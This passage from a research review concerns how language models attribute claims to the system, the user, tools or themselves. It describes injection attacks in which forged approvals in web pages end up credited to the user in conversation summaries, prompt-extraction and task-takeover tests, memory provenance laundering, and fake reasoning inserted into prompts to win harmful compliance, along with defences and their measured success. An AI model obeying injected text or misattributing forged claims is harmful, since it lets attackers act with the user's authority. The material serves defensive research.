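The new model had a different weakness. It obeyed the system's main instruction when that came first, but often failed to when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before it. In one test, accuracy dropped from 100% to below 50%. Inserting meaningless tokens, or changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place, had a similar effect. The model had learned to give authority to whatever was nearest the start of the text. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that their probes were less likely to classify a token as system text the further it was from the start.

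To make the role itself easier to detect, Wang, Jiang and colleagues left a gap in the position numbers between the system and user tokens. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token moves from k + 1 to k + 1 + d, where d is 256 or 512. Without any swapped examples, this raised success against the same extraction attempts from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2 9B. The gains were smaller against attempts to take over the task (33% to 37% in Llama and 37% to 50% in Gemma). Training the special boundary tokens more heavily made little difference. But the study had only two roles, and a gap between them would not help a model find its own statements among dozens of later turns.

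Some training carries over to new roles. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning about whether a system or user instruction takes priority. Although the training included no tool results, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on conflicts involving tools rose from 33% to 39%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends role embeddings to five levels of authority, several of them within the system prompt. This allows finer distinctions between speakers, but each token still gets a single label.

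### When the model restates a claim

A speaker label no longer identifies a claim's origin once someone else repeats the claim. When the model summarises the launch example, role embeddings would mark the user's date and the page's price as the model's own output, as a role tag would.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of loss formally and calls it semantic laundering. Let T(t) be the set of restrictions attached to a text t, and let φ be a rewrite such as a summary or translation. Laundering occurs when

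T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

which means that the new text keeps the content but loses at least one restriction. In the paper's example, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". Software that looks for the confidential project's name would find nothing to protect in the last version.

A label therefore has to be attached to the claim itself and stay with it through each rewrite. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) examines a memory system that gives less weight to claims from less trusted channels. When an attacker's false claim arrived through a trusted tool and was given the tool's level of trust, the attack succeeded every time. It never succeeded when the claim kept the label of its untrusted origin. The researchers specified how the labels should behave but did not build a mechanism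 to carry them through a real system.

Their results also show the danger of using a source label to decide whether a claim is true. When correct information came through a low-trust channel, the system's accuracy on conflicting claims fell from 100% to 54% on average, because the rule that blocked false claims also blocked true corrections. If a label records only where a claim came from, the model can still check the claim.

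It also matters whether the model or the surrounding platform keeps the source label. In one set of artificial scenarios in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), six small models removed or weakened the source information in 87% to 100% of cases when they wrote memories. When the platform kept the labels, none of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, and the system still completed the harmless tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping the source when a system writes or condenses a memory, because nobody can recover it later from the wording alone.

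### Labels that the harness can check

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the methods nine coding agents use to prepare a conversation for summary. Five agents turn the conversation into plain text with the speaker's name before each message, so a line in a web page can look exactly like a message from the user. Their summaries attributed a forged approval to the user in 87% to 100% of cases. The other four agents pass each message to the summarising model with its role in a separate field, and none of their summaries contained this error. The forged words often appeared in those summaries, but as something the model had read in a document. A summary can therefore preserve a claim's origin if the model writing it receives that information.

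For the five vulnerable agents, Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that runs after the summary. The harness still has the user's real messages, so code can compare them with everything the summary attributes to the user. The check relabels unsupported statements as unattributed instead of deleting them. It caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. An instruction telling the summarising model to ignore such injections stopped only 13% to 25%. The simplest fix is to alter speaker labels inside a document before converting the conversation to plain text.

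The same check might catch innocent mistakes. If a summary wrongly stated that the user had chosen Riverside Hall, the code would find no user message supporting it. But the experiment tested forged approvals, so its 77% may not apply to the model's own suggestions. The comparison would also be harder if the user had only asked whether the hall had parking, because the name would appear in a real message.

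Some information about where text came from is already missing when a message reaches the harness. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied messages in which a user pastes a text for editing and then types their own comment below it. They gave 20 models 300 such tasks and counted how often the comment ended up in the edited text.

| Model | Comment on the next line | Blank line before the comment | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction |
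|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction told the model to leave out anything outside the markers. Markers alone significantly reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models, while a blank line helped none of them. Errors were more common when the comment fit the pasted text, as when a user typed a code comment below some code. Opus included the comment in 56% of these cases.

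Since September 2026, Claude Code's chat box in the VS Code editor has marked pasted text that is longer than 800 characters or has more than two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues note that this rule would leave a third of their examples unmarked. They add that if a user wrote a message elsewhere and pasted in the whole thing, the mark wouldn't show which parts were the user's own words and which were copied.

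Developers could combine these methods in a record for each claim, with its text, its origin, a pointer to the original words and a note of whether the user has confirmed it. The model would cite the record whenever it restated the claim, and the harness would check the citation and show the claim's origin in later sessions. The harness could also choose role embeddings by origin, so that a date the user gave, such as "14 May", kept the user's label in a summary. Memory systems already store parts of such a record, but using it to choose embeddings is only a proposal. The model might also cite the wrong record.

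### Training on questions about sources

A model also needs to learn to use this information when it answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to state whether a user's suggestion influenced their answer. The researchers determined whether it had by comparing the answer with four others that the model gave to the same question under changed conditions. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model rarely gave that answer without it, and as merely agreeing with the model's answer if the model usually gave the same answer anyway.

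After the training, the models' statements scored 0.86 on the test set. A rival method, which trains models to acknowledge such influences in their reasoning, scored 0.74, but its answers to users revealed the influences no better than chance. The training had to include the answer as well as the statement, because when the researchers trained only the statement, 109 of 120 responses left out the final answer.

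A model could learn in a similar way to identify who made a claim, and the correct answers would be easier to obtain. The harness records which message introduced each claim in an artificial conversation, so it could generate thousands of source questions with known answers. The same claim would have to come from the user in some conversations and from the model or a tool in others. Otherwise, the model could learn to guess the source from the type of claim, such as attributing dates to users and prices to web pages. *HEAR Who Said What* applies a similar idea to speech, training on pairs of recordings in which a different voice calls for a different answer.

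Nobody has shown that such training would give a model a general ability to track sources. The training that taught models to disown inserted replies made some of them worse at answering a differently worded question about tampering. Any test should therefore use topics and question wordings that the training did not include.

### The same claim from every source

A good test would present identical claims from the model, the user and a tool. Researchers can't dictate what a model will generate, so they would have to collect its claims first. They could ask it for details of an invented event, each in one short sentence, such as "The hall has a loading bay at the back". They would then make copies of the conversation in which that sentence appears in a user's message or a tool result instead. Another copy would leave the claim out, to measure how often the model names a source for something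 it has never encountered.

This matches the length and wording of the claims, but leaves them all in the model's own style. The model should therefore write some of its claims like chat messages and others like web pages, and each style should appear equally often under each source. Style can have a large effect. Ye and colleagues inserted fake reasoning into prompts to make models comply with harmful requests, and rewording it in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The researchers should also vary the order of the claims and remove hidden formatting.

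They would ask about each claim at one of four points.

| When the question comes | What the model can read | What a new error at this point would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The original statement, just above | The model misreads the role or relies on style |
| After 50 unrelated turns | The original statement, far back | The model fails to find it |
| After the model has restated the claim | The original and the restatement | The model takes the latest speaker for the origin |
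| In a new session | Only the saved notes | The notes omit the source or the model ignores it |

The possible answers would be "you", "me", "a tool" and "nobody". The researchers should vary the order of these answers and the wording of the question, such as "Who told you that?" or "Was that your idea or mine?" Ranjan and colleagues found that the order of the answer options changed the odds of a copying error by a factor of 1.4. The researchers should score only claims that the model can reproduce correctly.

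A person should also read the notes that the model receives in the new session. If a careful reader can't work out a claim's source from them either, the notes are at fault. Some runs could also include a false label on a claim whose original statement is still available, to test whether the model relies on the label or checks the text.

### How many questions

Four sources (counting "nobody") and four points in time give 16 combinations. With 200 claims in each, the test needs 3,200 questions for each version of a model. When a model is right half the time, the 95% margin of error for one combination is

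1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two versions of the model is about 10 points if each version gets different claims. Giving both versions the same claims usually makes the comparison more precise, because the researchers can look only at the claims on which the two differ. Panthi and colleagues did this in their study. Between the plain and marked versions of the tasks, Opus made the error only without markers in 54 cases and only with them in 3.

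These margins assume the answers are independent, which is unlikely for claims from one conversation. With ten claims per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the margin grows from 7 to almost 10 points. Many short conversations are therefore better than a few long ones.

### A better score without better memory

Suppose a developer trains a model on source questions and finds that it now recognises 65% of its own claims, up from 55%. If the developer tested 200 claims before the training and another 200 after it, this improvement would be statistically significant on a standard test. Under the threshold model, it could occur without any gain in source memory.

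With the values from the earlier example (D = 0.8 for recognising a claim, d = 0.5 for remembering its source and b = 0.5 for guessing that it is old), the model's accuracy on its own claims is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × g + 0.2 × 0.5 × g = 0.4 + 0.5g

where g is the probability of guessing "self". If the training only raises g from 0.3 to 0.5, accuracy rises from 55% to 65%. The last column of the table shows a model whose source memory really has improved, with d at 0.7 and g still at 0.3.

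| Result | Before training | Only guessing changes | Source memory improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own claims called "self" | 55% | 65% | 66% |
| User's claims called "user" | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| User's claims called "self" | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| New claims called "self" | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| New claims called "user" | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The two trained models are almost equally good at recognising their own claims, but one has become worse at recognising the user's claims and the other better. Subtracting the third row from the first and dividing the result by D gives d values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

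New claims give a direct but rough estimate of g. A model that accepts 10% of 200 new claims gives only 20 answers for estimating g, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Fitting the threshold model to all the answers at once is more precise. With a tool as a third source, g becomes three guessing probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers should also fit the threshold model separately for each writing style, since people's guesses about AI text depended on its style in ways that a single value of g could not capture.

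### Whether the model acts on the source

Researchers should score what a model says about a claim's source separately from how it acts, just as Wang, Mahajan and colleagues recommend separate scores for detecting and resisting inserted text. Actions should be tested in fresh copies of the conversation without the source question, because that question could remind the model to be careful.

In one copy, the user might ask the model to send out the invitations. The model should check with the user first if it suggested the venue itself, and go ahead if the user chose it. Suppose it asks for confirmation in 60% of cases when the venue was its own idea and in 10% when it was the user's. The 50-point gap measures how much the source affects its behaviour. A model that asked in 60% and 55% of cases would be just as cautious with its own suggestions, but it would hardly distinguish them from the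 user's and would annoy people by questioning their decisions.

Another copy could contain a request for a progress report that doesn't mention sources, and researchers could count the claims that the model credits to the wrong person. A third could contain a request to calculate the income from ticket sales using the price on the event page. A model that has learned to ignore everything from tools would never mistake the page's price for the user's, but it would fail this task.
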